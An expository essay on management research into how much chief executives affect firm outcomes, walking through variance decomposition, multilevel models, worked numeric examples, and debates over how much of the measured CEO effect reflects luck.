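# How much executives steer outcomes, and what this implies for AI agents in executive roles

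## What it means to say that an executive steers an outcome

A chief executive officer (CEO) heads a company, reports to its board of directors and directs its other managers. Researchers in management, economics and sociology have disagreed for more than fifty years about how much the choice of CEO changes what happens to the company. The answer matters for what executives should earn and how boards should choose and dismiss them. It also matters for a newer proposal, that an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings) might take over some or all of an executive's decisions.

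Historians had a similar dispute earlier. In lectures he gave in 1840, Thomas Carlyle treated world history as the work of a few great individuals. A generation before, Hegel also thought such figures were pivotal, but believed they were bound to appear once change was due. On Hegel's view, someone can be both pivotal and replaceable. Much of the confusion about executives comes from treating whether they are pivotal and whether they are replaceable as the same question.

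### Leadership and constraint

Some theorists hold that leaders shape the fate of their organisations. *When Does Leadership Matter?* (Wasserman, Anand and Nohria, 2010) describes this view as one in which a chief executive decides which opportunities the firm pursues, and so shapes its strategy, structure and culture. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) adds that chief executives choose senior staff, set incentives and motivate employees.

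Their opponents include organisational ecologists, who study populations of firms much as biologists study populations of animals. They argue that a new chief executive inherits facilities, habits and a culture that nobody can change quickly, and comes under pressure to adopt the policies other firms regard as normal. Hambrick and Quigley add limits particular to a firm or executive, such as a predecessor who stays on as chair of the board, a dominant founding family, or the executive's own attachment to the status quo.

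Few people who try to measure executives' influence hold either view in its pure form. *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) describes their dispute as one over how much managers matter, since everyone grants that they matter somewhat. Others ask when managers matter, which depends on their discretion, the room they have to choose. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do CEOs Matter?* presents that question as a way out of the either-or debate.

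Reputation is a poor guide to how much executives steer outcomes. Quigley and Hambrick recall that Americans in the 1950s saw their chief executives as bland and interchangeable, and that by the 1990s some were celebrities who typically earned several times as much as the executives under them. A common explanation for this change is the "romance of leadership", the habit of crediting or blaming leaders for results that have other causes, but the change could also reflect a real increase in chief executives' influence.

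Data did not settle the dispute either. In 1972 the sociologist Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published a pioneering study that estimated how much of the variation in company performance was associated with year, industry, firm and leader. Other writers cited it as the main evidence that leaders have little impact, but Thomas (1988) argued that this study and those modelled on it showed that individual leaders matter. Readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers because "leaders matter" can mean at least four different things.

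### Four quantities behind one phrase

Suppose a firm's annual return on assets (ROA) is 2% when nobody is in charge, 10% under manager A and 11% under manager B. ROA is net income divided by total assets, and it is the usual performance measure in this research. A company with $1 billion in assets and $100 million in annual net income has an ROA of 10%.

The *cost of absence* is what an organisation loses when nobody, or a distracted person, does the executive's job. For this firm it is 8 points of ROA if the missing manager is A and 9 if it is B, which on $1 billion of assets means $80 million or $90 million a year. The *replacement difference* is the gap between results under the incumbent and results under the successor the firm would actually get. If A leaves and B takes over, the firm gains 1 point, or $10 million. This firm could therefore replace its chief executive with little effect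 on its results, but would be in serious trouble without one.

In that definition, the successor a firm "would in fact get" is whoever the board can find and persuade to take the job, not the best manager alive or an average one. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, in *Good and Bad CEOs*, reason that if capable chief executives of every type were plentiful, and firms could match with them freely, a firm whose chief executive died would soon hire a similar one and little would change. They studied such deaths and found that investors often expected large changes, for better or for worse. A replacement difference therefore depends on the pool of candidates and the skill of the board as well as on the incumbent. The same manager would have a large replacement difference at a firm with no plausible deputy and a small one at a firm with several.

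The *CEO effect* is the share of the variation in company performance that is statistically associated with which person is chief executive. Variation here means variance: take each result's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. In its simplest form,

CEO effect = variance that goes with the person ÷ total variance.

Suppose many firms are like the one above, half with a manager like A and half with a manager like B. Each manager moves results half a point away from the average of 10.5%, so the variance due to managers is 0.25. Suppose also that everything else (booms, slumps, industry differences, luck) varies independently of the managers, with a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. The CEO effect is the managers' share of the total variance, which is 0.25 divided by 25.25, or about 1%.

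If every firm had an equally good manager, at 10%, the variance associated with the person would fall to zero, and so would the CEO effect, although each firm would still lose 8 points if its manager vanished. If instead one firm in ten had nobody in charge and the rest had managers like A, the gap between led and leaderless firms would contribute a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 8², or 5.76. The share of variance associated with who is in charge, if anyone, would then rise to about 19%. The share changes because the mix of firms changes, even though a manager can do as much for a firm in all these cases.

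The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about heredity in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, a reprint of a 1974 article). He explained that genes may account for little of the variation in a trait within a population either because they have little effect on the trait or because everybody carries the same ones. An analysis of variance gives the same result in both cases. Discover's *Genetic vs. heritable trait* uses the example of the number of fingers on a hand. Genes cause a hand to develop five fingers, but nearly everyone has five, so there is almost no variation for genetic differences to explain.

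A CEO effect is a share of the variance in profit, not a share of the profit itself. Hambrick and Quigley put most earlier estimates for the profitability of American companies at 10–20%, but this does not mean that chief executives made 10–20% of the profit. Lewontin illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks does not show who contributed more. A chief executive's work is closer to the second case, because the executive's decisions take effect through staff, machines and customers. Lieberson himself later turned against this use of explained variance. In his 1985 book, which Vallet (2004) reviews in *À propos d’un ouvrage peu connu dans la sociologie française*, he argued that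 the variance a factor explains cannot establish its importance, and that explaining why a thing exists is a different task from explaining why it varies.

The CEO effect is still useful for describing how much of the variation among existing firms is associated with the people who now run them. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if firms began choosing from candidates unlike any in the data.

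A manager's effect can also depend on the firm, a complication Lewontin works out for genes and environments. Suppose A earns 10% at a stable firm and 4% at a firm in crisis, while B earns 7% at either. With equal numbers of stable and troubled firms, A and B both average 7%, so a ranking of managers would rank them equally. Yet choosing one over the other makes a difference of 3 percentage points at every firm. It may therefore be impossible to say how good a manager is without specifying the firm.

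The fourth quantity is *influence on policies*, as opposed to results. Manager A might close the oldest plant and pay the savings out as dividends, while B keeps the plant open and borrows to modernise it. Their returns differ by a single point, but for the people who work at the plant the choice of manager decides nearly everything. Jenter and colleagues observed something of this kind after chief executives died: sales growth, dividends and cash holdings changed by unusually large amounts, while average operating performance did not change significantly. (The average hides a good deal, since performance rose at some firms and fell at others.)

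Executives also control a firm's policies more directly than its profit, so a decision to adopt a policy is much easier to trace to a person than a profitable year is. In *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) studied corporate social responsibility because profit depends on so much that no executive controls. Corporate social responsibility is what a firm does for staff, communities or the environment beyond its legal duties. In a 2007 survey they cite, 71% of firms said the chief executive was in charge of this strategy. They linked about 30% of the variance in firms' social responsibility ratings to the chief executive. Their claim that chance plays no part in these outcomes goes too far, since rating agencies measure social responsibility differently and a rating can change when the policy has not.

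### Fixed effects and abnormal returns

Most research on these quantities uses one of two statistical tools. The first is the fixed effect, a constant amount by which the results of one unit (a year, an industry, a firm or a person) are above or below what the analyst would otherwise expect. To estimate it, the analyst gives each unit a dummy variable, a column of data with 1 in that unit's rows and 0 in all others.

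Wernicke and colleagues illustrate the idea with a firm that has three chief executives in turn, each for the same number of years. The firm scores 5 under the first, 10 under the second and 12 under the third, for an average of 9. The second chief executive's contribution is 1 point relative to that average and 5 points relative to the predecessor. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives the second chief executive less credit because the third, whom the firm had not yet hired, did well. Much of the disagreement over the size of the CEO effect comes from choices of baseline like this one.

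If a firm has the same chief executive throughout the data, the firm's average and the executive's average are the same number, and no calculation can separate the executive's effect from the firm's. Researchers are therefore particularly interested in managers who change employers. In this research, a manager fixed effect is the part of a firm's policies or results that follows a manager from one firm to another.

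The other tool is the abnormal return, which is a share's return over a short period minus the return expected from the market's movement. If a company's shares fall 4% on the day it announces its chief executive's death, and the expected fall was 1%, the abnormal return is −3%. Share prices react within days, long before the effects show up in accounts. The abnormal return roughly measures a replacement difference, because investors compare the incumbent they have lost with the successor they expect.

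Investors can be wrong about the successor. They may also have seen the change coming, in which case part of the share price movement happened earlier. A share price also reflects value to shareholders, which is narrower than performance. Jenter and colleagues note that when the price rises on a chief executive's death, the person may have been a poor match for the firm or may have cost too much.

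### Why comparing good and bad firms fails

Comparing the executives of thriving and failing firms can't by itself show whether executives matter, because executives aren't assigned to firms at random. Jenter and colleagues point out that better firms probably attract better people. A star executive's record therefore partly reflects the quality of the firms that could hire them.

Following one firm through a change of leader avoids that difficulty, but firms tend to change leaders when other things are changing too. A firm that normally earns a return of 8% might lose a large customer, drop to 3% and dismiss its chief executive. If it happens to gain a new customer the next year and its return goes back to 8%, the successor seems to have added 5 points but did nothing to cause the gain. Similarly, when a founder retires at the peak of a boom, the successor seems to have caused the fall in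 returns that follows.

The standard remedy is to compare firms of the same size, in the same industry, in the same year. Lieberson's 1985 book is largely an argument against trusting this remedy. In the example that Vallet retells, pupils at private schools get better results than pupils at public ones, and a researcher who suspects that family background explains the gap compares only pupils of similar background. But something led some of those similar families to choose a private school, perhaps greater ambition for their children, and ambition can raise results too. Selection therefore still affects the comparison within the matched groups. Lieberson showed that the adjusted estimate can then be further from the truth than the raw one, and may even show an effect in the wrong direction.

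Suppose two retailers are the same size, and one hires a celebrated outsider as chief executive while the other promotes its finance director. The first may have a more alert board or more patient owners, and either could raise its profits no matter who took the job.

Lieberson also warns against comparison groups that the cause has itself affected. Sweden was neutral in the Second World War, but its birth rates still moved with the events of the war, so it is a flawed baseline for measuring the war's effect on births in Norway. Similarly, a chief executive who wins customers from rivals lowers the rivals' returns, so an analyst who compares the firm with those rivals will overstate what the executive did for the firm.

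The other warning is that removing a cause may not undo its effect. A chief executive who underfunds research may be dismissed before the company runs short of new products. The damage then appears in the successor's results, making it seem that the dismissal achieved nothing.

Researchers would therefore like to study a change of leader that nobody chose and that coincides with nothing else. Death in office comes closer than most events, since the board does not decide it. But the firm soon appoints another chief executive, so its later results are evidence about the difference between two people. Measuring the harm from having nobody in the role requires other evidence, such as periods when the chief executive is still in post but not at work.

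## Splitting company performance between year, industry, firm and chief executive

The oldest statistical work on executives uses company accounts. Researchers collect the yearly profits of many firms over a decade or two, record who ran each firm each year, and estimate how much of the variation in profit is associated with the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive. This method, called variance decomposition, is the usual source of estimates of the CEO effect.

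The model is a sum:

performance = overall average + year + industry + firm + chief executive + remainder

Each term is measured in percentage points. If ROA averages 6% across all firms and years, a boom year might add 1 point, a poor industry might subtract 2, a strong firm might add 3 and its chief executive might add 1, for a total of 9%. If the firm actually earned 10%, the remainder is 1 point. The chief executive's term in the sum is the same in every year of their tenure, so the effect of one brilliant year among several ordinary ones goes mostly into the remainder, along with the effects of events such as warehouse fires and lawsuits.

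A component's share is the variation it accounts for divided by the total variation. Analysts usually measure variation by the sum of squares, which is the variance before averaging.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms in the same industry each have two chief executives in succession, and each executive serves two years. Firm A earns 4% and 6% under its first chief executive, then 10% and 12% under its second. Firm B earns 2% and 4% under its first, then 4% and 6% under its second. For simplicity, assume the calendar year has no effect.

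The overall average is 6%. The squared distances from it are 4, 0, 16 and 36 for firm A and 16, 4, 4 and 0 for firm B, so the total sum of squares is 80.

Firm A averages 8% and firm B averages 4%, each 2 points from the overall average. Each of the eight results therefore adds 2², or 4, to the firm component, making it 32, or 40% of the total.

Firm A's heads average 5% and 11%, each 3 points from the firm's average, and contribute 4 × 9 = 36. Firm B's heads average 3% and 5%, each 1 point from the firm's average, and contribute 4 × 1 = 4. Together they make the chief-executive component 40, or 50% of the total. Each result is 1 point from its head's average, which leaves a remainder of 8, or 10%.

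Now suppose the analyst enters the chief executives before the firms. The four chief executives' averages are 1, 5, 3 and 1 points from the overall average of 6%. The squares of those distances add up to 36, and with two years per chief executive the sum is 72, or 90% of the total. Adding the firms then explains nothing more, because each chief executive ran only one firm.

So the CEO effect is 50% or 90%, depending on the order of entry. The disputed 40% comes from the gap between the two firms' averages. Firm A may have better products, or it may have hired better CEOs both times, and we can't tell which from these eight figures. If we added 5 points to firm A's component and subtracted 5 from each of its CEOs' components, the model would fit the data equally well.

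Nearly all researchers enter year, industry and firm before the chief executive. Hambrick and Quigley defend this order by arguing that those conditions depend less on the chief executive than the other components do. They mention one exception, a 1981 study in which Weiner and Mahoney entered the chief executive first and found a much larger effect. The usual order is cautious because it assigns to the firm all the variance that could belong to either the firm or the chief executive, including any that comes from a long run of good appointments.

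Some researchers avoid choosing an order by entering all the components at once. They credit each component only with the variance that no other component could explain, and put the rest in a "shared" category. In the example, the chief executives get 50%, the firms get nothing and 40% is shared.

Many recent studies use multilevel models, which account for the nesting of years within a chief executive's tenure, chief executives within a firm, and firms within an industry. *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?* (Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues, 2024) explains that this nesting violates the older methods' assumption that errors at different levels are independent, which can bias their estimates. A multilevel model also treats firms and executives as random draws from a larger population, which affects how the disputed variance is assigned. Because only a few people have run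 each firm, two identical firms would have different average performance if they had hired different people. The analyst estimates how large that difference would be and attributes it to the chief executives.

In the example, the analyst divides each sum of squares by the number of independent comparisons behind it. For years within tenures, this gives 8 ÷ 4 = 2, the variance of the remainder. For chief executives within firms, it gives 40 ÷ 2 = 20. This is the remainder's 2 plus twice the chief executives' variance, because each served two years, so their variance is 9. For firms, it gives 32 ÷ 1 = 32. This is the 20 plus four times the firms' variance, because each firm has four results, so their variance is 3. The three variances add up to 14, and the chief executives' share is 9 ÷ 14, or 64%.

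| Method | Firm | Chief executive | Shared | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm first | 40% | 50% | – | 10% |
| Chief executive first | 0% | 90% | – | 10% |
| Both at once | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Multilevel model | 21% | 64% | – | 14% |

Nobody should trust a multilevel estimate from two firms, but real data often show the same upward shift.

### Estimates from real companies

Lieberson and O'Connor studied 167 large American corporations in 13 industries, measuring performance by return on sales (profit divided by revenue). They entered the leader into the analysis last, after year, industry and firm. Weiner repeated the analysis in 1978 with a slightly later period and found a smaller share for the leader. Thomas tried to fix the problems of these early designs by studying large retailers in the United Kingdom, and concluded that individual leaders make a difference. Wasserman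 and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2001, used essentially Lieberson and O'Connor's method on a sample three times the size. Mackey (2008), in *The effect of CEOs on firm performance*, argued that such methods systematically understate the chief executive's share relative to those of industry and firm.

| Study | Sample (US firms) | Method | Measure | CEO effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
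| Lieberson and O'Connor | 167 firms, 1946–1965 | Chief executive last | Return on sales | 14.5% |
| Weiner | 193 firms, 1956–1974 | Chief executive last | Return on sales | 8.7% |
| Wasserman and colleagues | 531 firms, 1979–1997 | Chief executive last | ROA | 14.7% |
| Mackey, repeating the 1972 design | 520 firms, 1992–2002 | Chief executive last | ROA | 12.9% |
| Mackey, expanded sample | 520 firms, 1992–2002 | Chief executive last | ROA | 23.8% |
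| Hambrick and Quigley | 315 firms, 1992–2011 | Chief executive last | ROA | 16.3% |
| Hambrick and Quigley | 315 firms, 1992–2011 | Multilevel | ROA | 20.4% |
| Kleindienst and colleagues | 2,414 firms, 2003–2017 | Multilevel | ROA | 17.8% |

Quigley and Graffin (2017) put the most common estimate near 15%, and add that all this work relies on association, not necessarily causality.

The choice of statistical method alone can produce a wider spread of estimates than the table shows. In 2007 Crossland and Hambrick studied 108 American firms and estimated a CEO effect on ROA of 13.4% when they entered all the components at once, and 30.4% when they used a technique that treats the components as independent random draws. Hambrick and Quigley think the second figure is probably too high, because the firms were not a random sample and the technique ignores nesting.

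Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, in *CEO Effects on Firm Value and Its Components*, got an even wider range from a single set of 628 firms and 961 chief executives. When they entered all the factors at once, the CEO effect on ROA was 22% with industry in the model and 32% without it. It rose to 65% when they used executives who had changed employers to separate the person from the firm. If the same manager earns an 11% return at one firm and 5% at another, the difference can't come from a fixed quality of the manager.

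The unexplained share was 27% in all three analyses, so none of them accounted for more of the companies' results than the others. In the 32% version, about a third of all the variance was shared and belonged to no component. In the 65% version, nearly all of that third was assigned to the chief executives. The higher figure therefore reflects how the shared variance was divided, not a large effect that cruder methods had missed.

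Mackey had earlier used a similar idea on 51 firms whose chief executives had led at least two companies. The chief executive accounted for 29% of the variance in performance, the firm for 8%, the industry for 6% and the year for 1%. However, Quigley and Hambrick point out that only about 5–7% of the chief executives in Mackey's wider sample had led more than one company, and that Mackey thought the estimate for them was probably biased. These executives had made an unusually large difference in their first post, and the firms that hired them next were looking for people who would do that. The 29% share is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a typical chief executive.

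Some of the differences come from the data. Before the mid-1970s few American companies used the title chief executive officer, so Lieberson and O'Connor recorded a change of leader whenever a firm got a new president or chairman. Quigley and Hambrick think this almost certainly introduced considerable error, since only one of the two was really in charge. Estimates also depend on the performance measure. Kleindienst and colleagues found a CEO effect of 17.8% on ROA but 21.9% on the market-to-book ratio, the market value of a company's shares divided by their value in its accounts. During the financial crisis the effect on accounting profits fell and the effect on market-to-book rose. They think this happened because executives had less money and freedom to act, while investors, who could no longer learn much from past accounts, paid more attention to who was in charge.

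Chief executives' effect on performance can also differ widely between industries. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's account of the 2001 paper, Wasserman and colleagues found that chief executives made the most difference where opportunities were scarce and the firm had plenty of resources, meaning low debt and spare staff or assets. They reasoned that an executive who misses a rare opportunity may wait years for another while a rival takes the missed one, and that missing an opportunity matters little where they are common. Kleindienst and colleagues conclude the opposite from the crisis, that executives matter more when opportunities are plentiful. But the crisis is a poor test of this disagreement because it reduced firms' resources and opportunities at the same time.

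### Measuring what each executive inherited

Hambrick and Quigley's main objection to the standard method is that it compares executives with the firm's long-run average, which includes their own results and those of any successors. In the worked example, firm A's results under its second head are 3 points above its average of 8%, but 6 points above the 5% that the first head left behind.

They therefore dropped the firm and industry labels in a method they call "CEO in context". They replaced the industry label with the ROA of all the other companies in the industry that year, weighted by size. They replaced the firm label with two measures of what each executive inherited: the firm's average ROA over the two years before the executive started, and its market-to-book ratio relative to the industry median. The second measure should capture a strong brand or a promising product that has not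 yet earned a profit.

On 4,866 firm-years (one firm observed for one year), the new method raised the CEO effect on ROA to 38.5% and lowered the firm's share from 29.8% under the standard method to 12.1%. It also reversed some ratings of individual chief executives. IBM's ROA averaged −4.4% in the two years before Lou Gerstner took over and 5.2% over his nine years. It averaged 9.4% under his successor, Sam Palmisano, who inherited a healthy company. The standard method compares both men with IBM's average for the whole period, which puts Gerstner 3.7 points below expectation and in the bottom quarter of all the chief executives studied. The new method puts him 6 points above expectation and in the top tenth.

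The IBM case is a good argument against firm labels but a weaker one for the figure of 38.5%. Firm and chief executive together accounted for 46% of the variance under the old method and 51% under the new one, so most of the increase in the executive's share came from variance previously assigned to the firm. Two measures taken before an executive arrives can't capture everything lasting about a firm, and whatever they miss is likely to be attributed to the executive. A new chief executive will also look better than they should if the company is recovering from a temporary slump. Hambrick and Quigley reply that their method can show a large CEO effect only if results differ from what executives inherited and from what rivals earned. That is true, but those differences can have causes other than the executive.

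They also ran a simulation in which they picked 30 successful executives and added 5 points of ROA to every year of their tenures. The new method recovered all 5 points for each executive, while a multilevel model recovered 2.8 on average. This shows that executives' real contributions can be miscounted as firm effects. It can't show that the new method distinguishes those contributions from luck, since 5 points from a lucky patent would have produced the same result.

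The other check compared industries by how much discretion executives have, using ratings that academic experts helped produce. The CEO effect rose from 28.3% in low-discretion industries to 35.0% in the middle group and 42.4% in high-discretion ones, whereas both older methods put the middle group lowest. The effect should rise in this way if the method measures influence. However, the ratings give weight to research spending, advertising and market growth, and the performance of firms in fast-changing industries such as computing may swing for reasons unrelated to who runs them.

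In *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 33,996 firm-years. They adjusted for the number of variables, because a model with hundreds of executive labels will fit almost any data better than one without them. The adjustment markedly reduced the CEO effect, to about a third of the variance in return on assets, and changed the other shares only moderately. The effect also tended to be smaller in larger firms and for executives with longer tenures. Some critics think CEO effects of any size largely reflect chance. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) reject this claim in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*.

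### Sixty years of American companies

Since the choice of method moves the estimate so much, comparisons that hold the method constant are more informative than any single figure. Quigley and Hambrick made one for 1,015 American firms and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009, a total of 18,467 firm-years. They split the period into three and ran the same analyses on each part. With the chief executive entered last, the shares of variance in ROA were:

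| Component | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Firm | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Chief executive | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

The CEO effect also rose from each period to the next for return on sales and for market-to-book, and in multilevel models. The pattern held among industries present for all 60 years, and executives were observed for about the same number of years in each period, so changing industries and shorter tenures can't easily explain it. A conference paper on Britain, *Do CEOs matter in the long run?*, finds that the effect rose by half between 1900 and 2009 but was lower than in the United States. Its sample covers 407 firms and 1,558 chief executives.

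Between 1950–1969 and 1990–2009, the share of variance in ROA associated with chief executives doubled, but the gap in profitability between firms with better-performing and worse-performing chief executives more than quadrupled. The gap grew faster because ROA also came to vary more among firms overall. Its typical standard deviation among firms in a given year rose from 3.7 points to 11.6. Variance is in squared units, so the spread associated with chief executives is the square root of their share multiplied by this standard deviation. That spread was roughly √0.078 × 3.7, or 1 point of ROA, in the first period and roughly √0.157 × 11.6, or 4.6 points, in the last.

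That describes the result more usefully than Quigley did in the University of Georgia news item *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they often receive?*. Quigley put the effect at about 25% and mistakenly called it a share of profit.

Quigley and Hambrick suggest several reasons for the rise. From the late 1970s, shareholders pressed executives to take bolder risks, competition sped up, and executives had more options, such as offshoring and alliances. Each change could have made executives' choices differ more from one another. Quigley and Hambrick did not test these explanations, and they accept that people may also have come to romanticise executives as results became harder to explain. The unexplained share also doubled, so executives do not account for all of the increased volatility in profits.

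### Chief executives and other senior managers

All these studies label each firm-year with only the chief executive's name, although chief executives work with finance directors, heads of divisions and other senior managers. If the same colleagues stay for most of a tenure, the studies count their contribution as the chief executive's.

Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance*, estimated how much of the variance in return on assets within each industry was due to chief executives and how much to other highly paid managers. Their sample covered 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other managers at 2,213 American firms between 2004 and 2017. On average, chief executives accounted for 9.8% of the variance and the other managers together for 7.4%, a difference that was only weakly significant. The chief executives' share was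 more than twice the other managers' in wholesale and retail, but smaller than theirs in one group of service industries.

The other managers' share of the variance depended more clearly on who had appointed them. Managers who joined the team under the current chief executive accounted for 5.7% of the variance, and those inherited from a predecessor for 1.9%. Under chief executives with more than six years in post, the shares were 5.4% and 0.3% respectively. Bolinger and colleagues conclude that chief executives gain influence over time through the people they hire, while their direct effect stays about the same.

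This is plausible, but long-serving chief executives have also had time to replace most of the team. The group they appointed may account for more variance because it has more people. Bolinger and colleagues say they can't use their data to separate this explanation from greater individual influence or better teamwork. Their model has no separate firm component, so lasting differences between firms can show up as differences between managers.

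## How much of the measured effect is luck

A CEO's average result over a few years includes luck that has not had time to even out. Variance decomposition counts that luck as part of the CEO effect, so it finds an effect even among companies where it makes no difference who is in charge.

### A CEO effect from random numbers

Suppose many firms each have 20 years of results and four successive chief executives who serve five years each. Every result is an independent random draw with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 100). Neither the firm nor the chief executive affects the results.

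Averaging independent draws divides their variance by the number of draws. A firm's 20-year average therefore has a variance of 100 ÷ 20 = 5, and a chief executive's five-year average has a variance of 100 ÷ 5 = 20. The firm labels account for 5% of the original variance of 100, and the chief-executive labels account for another 15% (20 − 5). The other 80% is unexplained.

For tenures of any length, the chief executives' share of pure noise is roughly

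(number of chief executives − number of firms) ÷ number of yearly results.

Here that is 3 for every 20 results, or 15%. If each firm had ten chief executives serving two years each, it would be 9/20, or 45%. With two serving ten years each, it would be 1/20, or 5%.

Lieberson and O'Connor estimated the CEO effect in real companies at 14.5%, and Wasserman and colleagues estimated it at 14.7%. Both are close to the 15% noise figure, but this is partly a coincidence, since that figure depends on CEO tenures and real results are not all noise. Still, a CEO effect of that size is not enough to show that chief executives matter.

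### Fitza's simulation and the reply

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tried the same thing with the tenures of real executives. The data covered 1,425 large American firms from 1993 to 2012 (19,746 firm-years), and the standard method gave a CEO effect on ROA of 17.7%. Fitza then replaced every ROA figure with a random number from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, but kept the year, industry, firm and CEO labels. Over 100 simulations, the CEO effect averaged 13.3%.

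Fitza treated the top of the simulations' 90% confidence interval, 13.8%, as the most that chance would produce. Subtracting that from the measured effect of 17.7% left 3.9%, and Fitza put the part of the effect that clearly exceeds chance at 3.9–5.0%. Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication for insurers, reported that over 70% of the effect in earlier studies could be due to luck, such as a scandal at a competitor or an accident at a supplier. Fitza argued that such events would cancel out over a long tenure, but that the average tenure is only four years.

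Quigley and Graffin replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (2017). They rebuilt the sample and got similar results, with a CEO effect of 18.0% in the real data and 11.0% in random numbers. Their random-number figure is lower mainly because they left out executives who served only one year, and a label that covers a single result fits it perfectly. The formula above gives the same figure, since 3,627 chief executives minus 1,399 firms, divided by 20,348 firm-years, is about 11%.

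They disagreed with Fitza about how to treat the noise figure. After they adjusted for the number of labels, as Keller and colleagues later did, the CEO effect was 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random numbers. A multilevel model gave 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random numbers.

Quigley and Graffin are right on this point. Fitza's simulated results are all noise, but in the real data the labels left only about 44% of the variance unexplained. If the unexplained part is independent noise, the chief-executive labels account for about 6 percentage points of it, so subtracting 11 or 13 points removes too much.

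Quigley and Graffin concede that they did not deal with luck that coincides with one person's tenure. A new chief executive may benefit from a product that a predecessor developed, or may inherit a disaster, as Mary Barra did with the ignition recall at General Motors. They expect such luck to hide real differences between executives as often as it creates false ones, and so to cancel out over a large sample.

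Luck that averages out to zero still increases the measured variance among executives. Suppose half of all chief executives add 1 point to their firm's return and half subtract 1, and that luck independently adds or subtracts another point with equal probability. A quarter of them will appear to add 2 points, a quarter to subtract 2, and half to make no difference. The measured variance is 2, while the variance in what the executives actually contributed is 1, even though luck has cancelled out the contributions of half of them.

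### Luck that lasts

Fitza's random numbers were independent, so a good year did not make the next year more likely to be good. In *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza answered Quigley and Graffin by changing this assumption. Fitza found that, under more realistic assumptions, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from that of chance, whichever method the analyst uses.

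Persistence is the realistic feature that matters most here. Suppose a firm normally earns 6%, but a patent raises this to 10% for five years. The patent takes effect in the second year of one chief executive's five-year tenure and expires after the first year of the next one's, though neither executive had anything to do with it.

| | Yearly returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First chief executive | 6%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 9.2% |
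| Second chief executive | 10%, 6%, 6%, 6%, 6% | 6.8% |

The second executive seems to have lowered the firm's return by 2.4 points, and the two labels account for 36% of the variance in these ten results. If the five good years had fallen at random, the executives would have split them three to two about four times out of five, and the labels would then have accounted for only 4% of the variance.

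The same thing happens on a larger scale. Take the firms with 20 years of random results again, but let some fraction of each year's luck carry over to the next, while the total variance stays the same. Nobody in charge makes any difference, so the true CEO effect is zero. The two main methods would give these estimates:

| Luck carried over each year | Chief executive last | Multilevel model |
|---|---|---|
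| None | 15% | 0% |
| 17% | 19% | 7% |
| 50% | 30% | 27% |
| 69% | 37% | 39% |

The multilevel model filters out independent noise completely, but it filters out little of the luck that persists from year to year. When half of one year's luck carries over to the next, the model attributes 27% of the variance to chief executives. Quigley and Hambrick's multilevel estimate for real American firms in 1990–2009 was 22.9%, according to *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* (Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2021).

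How much luck carries over from one year to the next is hard to estimate. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) estimated year-to-year carry-over in American company data at 17% for return on assets and 69% for a close variant, operating return on assets. Not all of this is luck, because a good chief executive who raises profits throughout a tenure also makes neighbouring years resemble each other.

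Fitza disagrees with Quigley and Graffin mainly about how to separate luck from a leader's effect. An analyst can estimate independent noise from how much results vary within each tenure, then subtract it. This doesn't work for a shock that lasts most of a tenure, because its effect on results looks the same as that of a good or bad leader.

Timing is the best remaining clue, because an executive's steady contribution should start and stop at handovers, while lasting luck can start at any time. Rönkkö and colleagues used a multilevel model that allows each year's result to depend on the last. They concluded that the much larger effects some recent studies report are spurious, but that Fitza's finding of a near-zero effect is also unwarranted. Their conclusion depends on modeling the persistence correctly, because any lasting luck left out of the model can still be mistaken for the effect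 of leadership.

### Shuffling the leaders

Berry and Fowler avoid having to describe the persistence at all. They ask whether the real dates of leaders' tenures fit the results better than random dates would. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Give each leader a label and measure what share of the variation in results the labels explain.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each firm, country or team, keeping each tenure whole and at its original length.
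3. Measure the fit again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often a shuffled order fits better than the real one.

Suppose a firm earns 10%, 10% and 4% in three years, with manager A in charge for the first two and manager B for the third. Differences between the managers then explain all of the variation. If B had served the first year and A the next two, A's years would be 10% and 4%, and differences between the managers would explain only 25% of the variation. One firm isn't enough to show that managers differ, because there are only two possible orders and the real one could easily fit better by luck. But if the real order fits better across hundreds of firms, managers probably do differ.

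The shuffle must keep each tenure whole. A five-year run of luck can then fall inside a shuffled tenure as easily as inside a real one, so it improves the fit of both. Shuffling single years would break up these runs and make the real tenures fit better even if leaders had no effect. The method also needs leaders who serve for different lengths of time, because swapping two leaders who each served two years would leave the fit unchanged.

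A good fit means little unless it is compared with the fit from shuffled labels. For American mayors, the real labels explained 60.8% of the variation in their cities' employment growth, while shuffled labels explained 60.6% on average.

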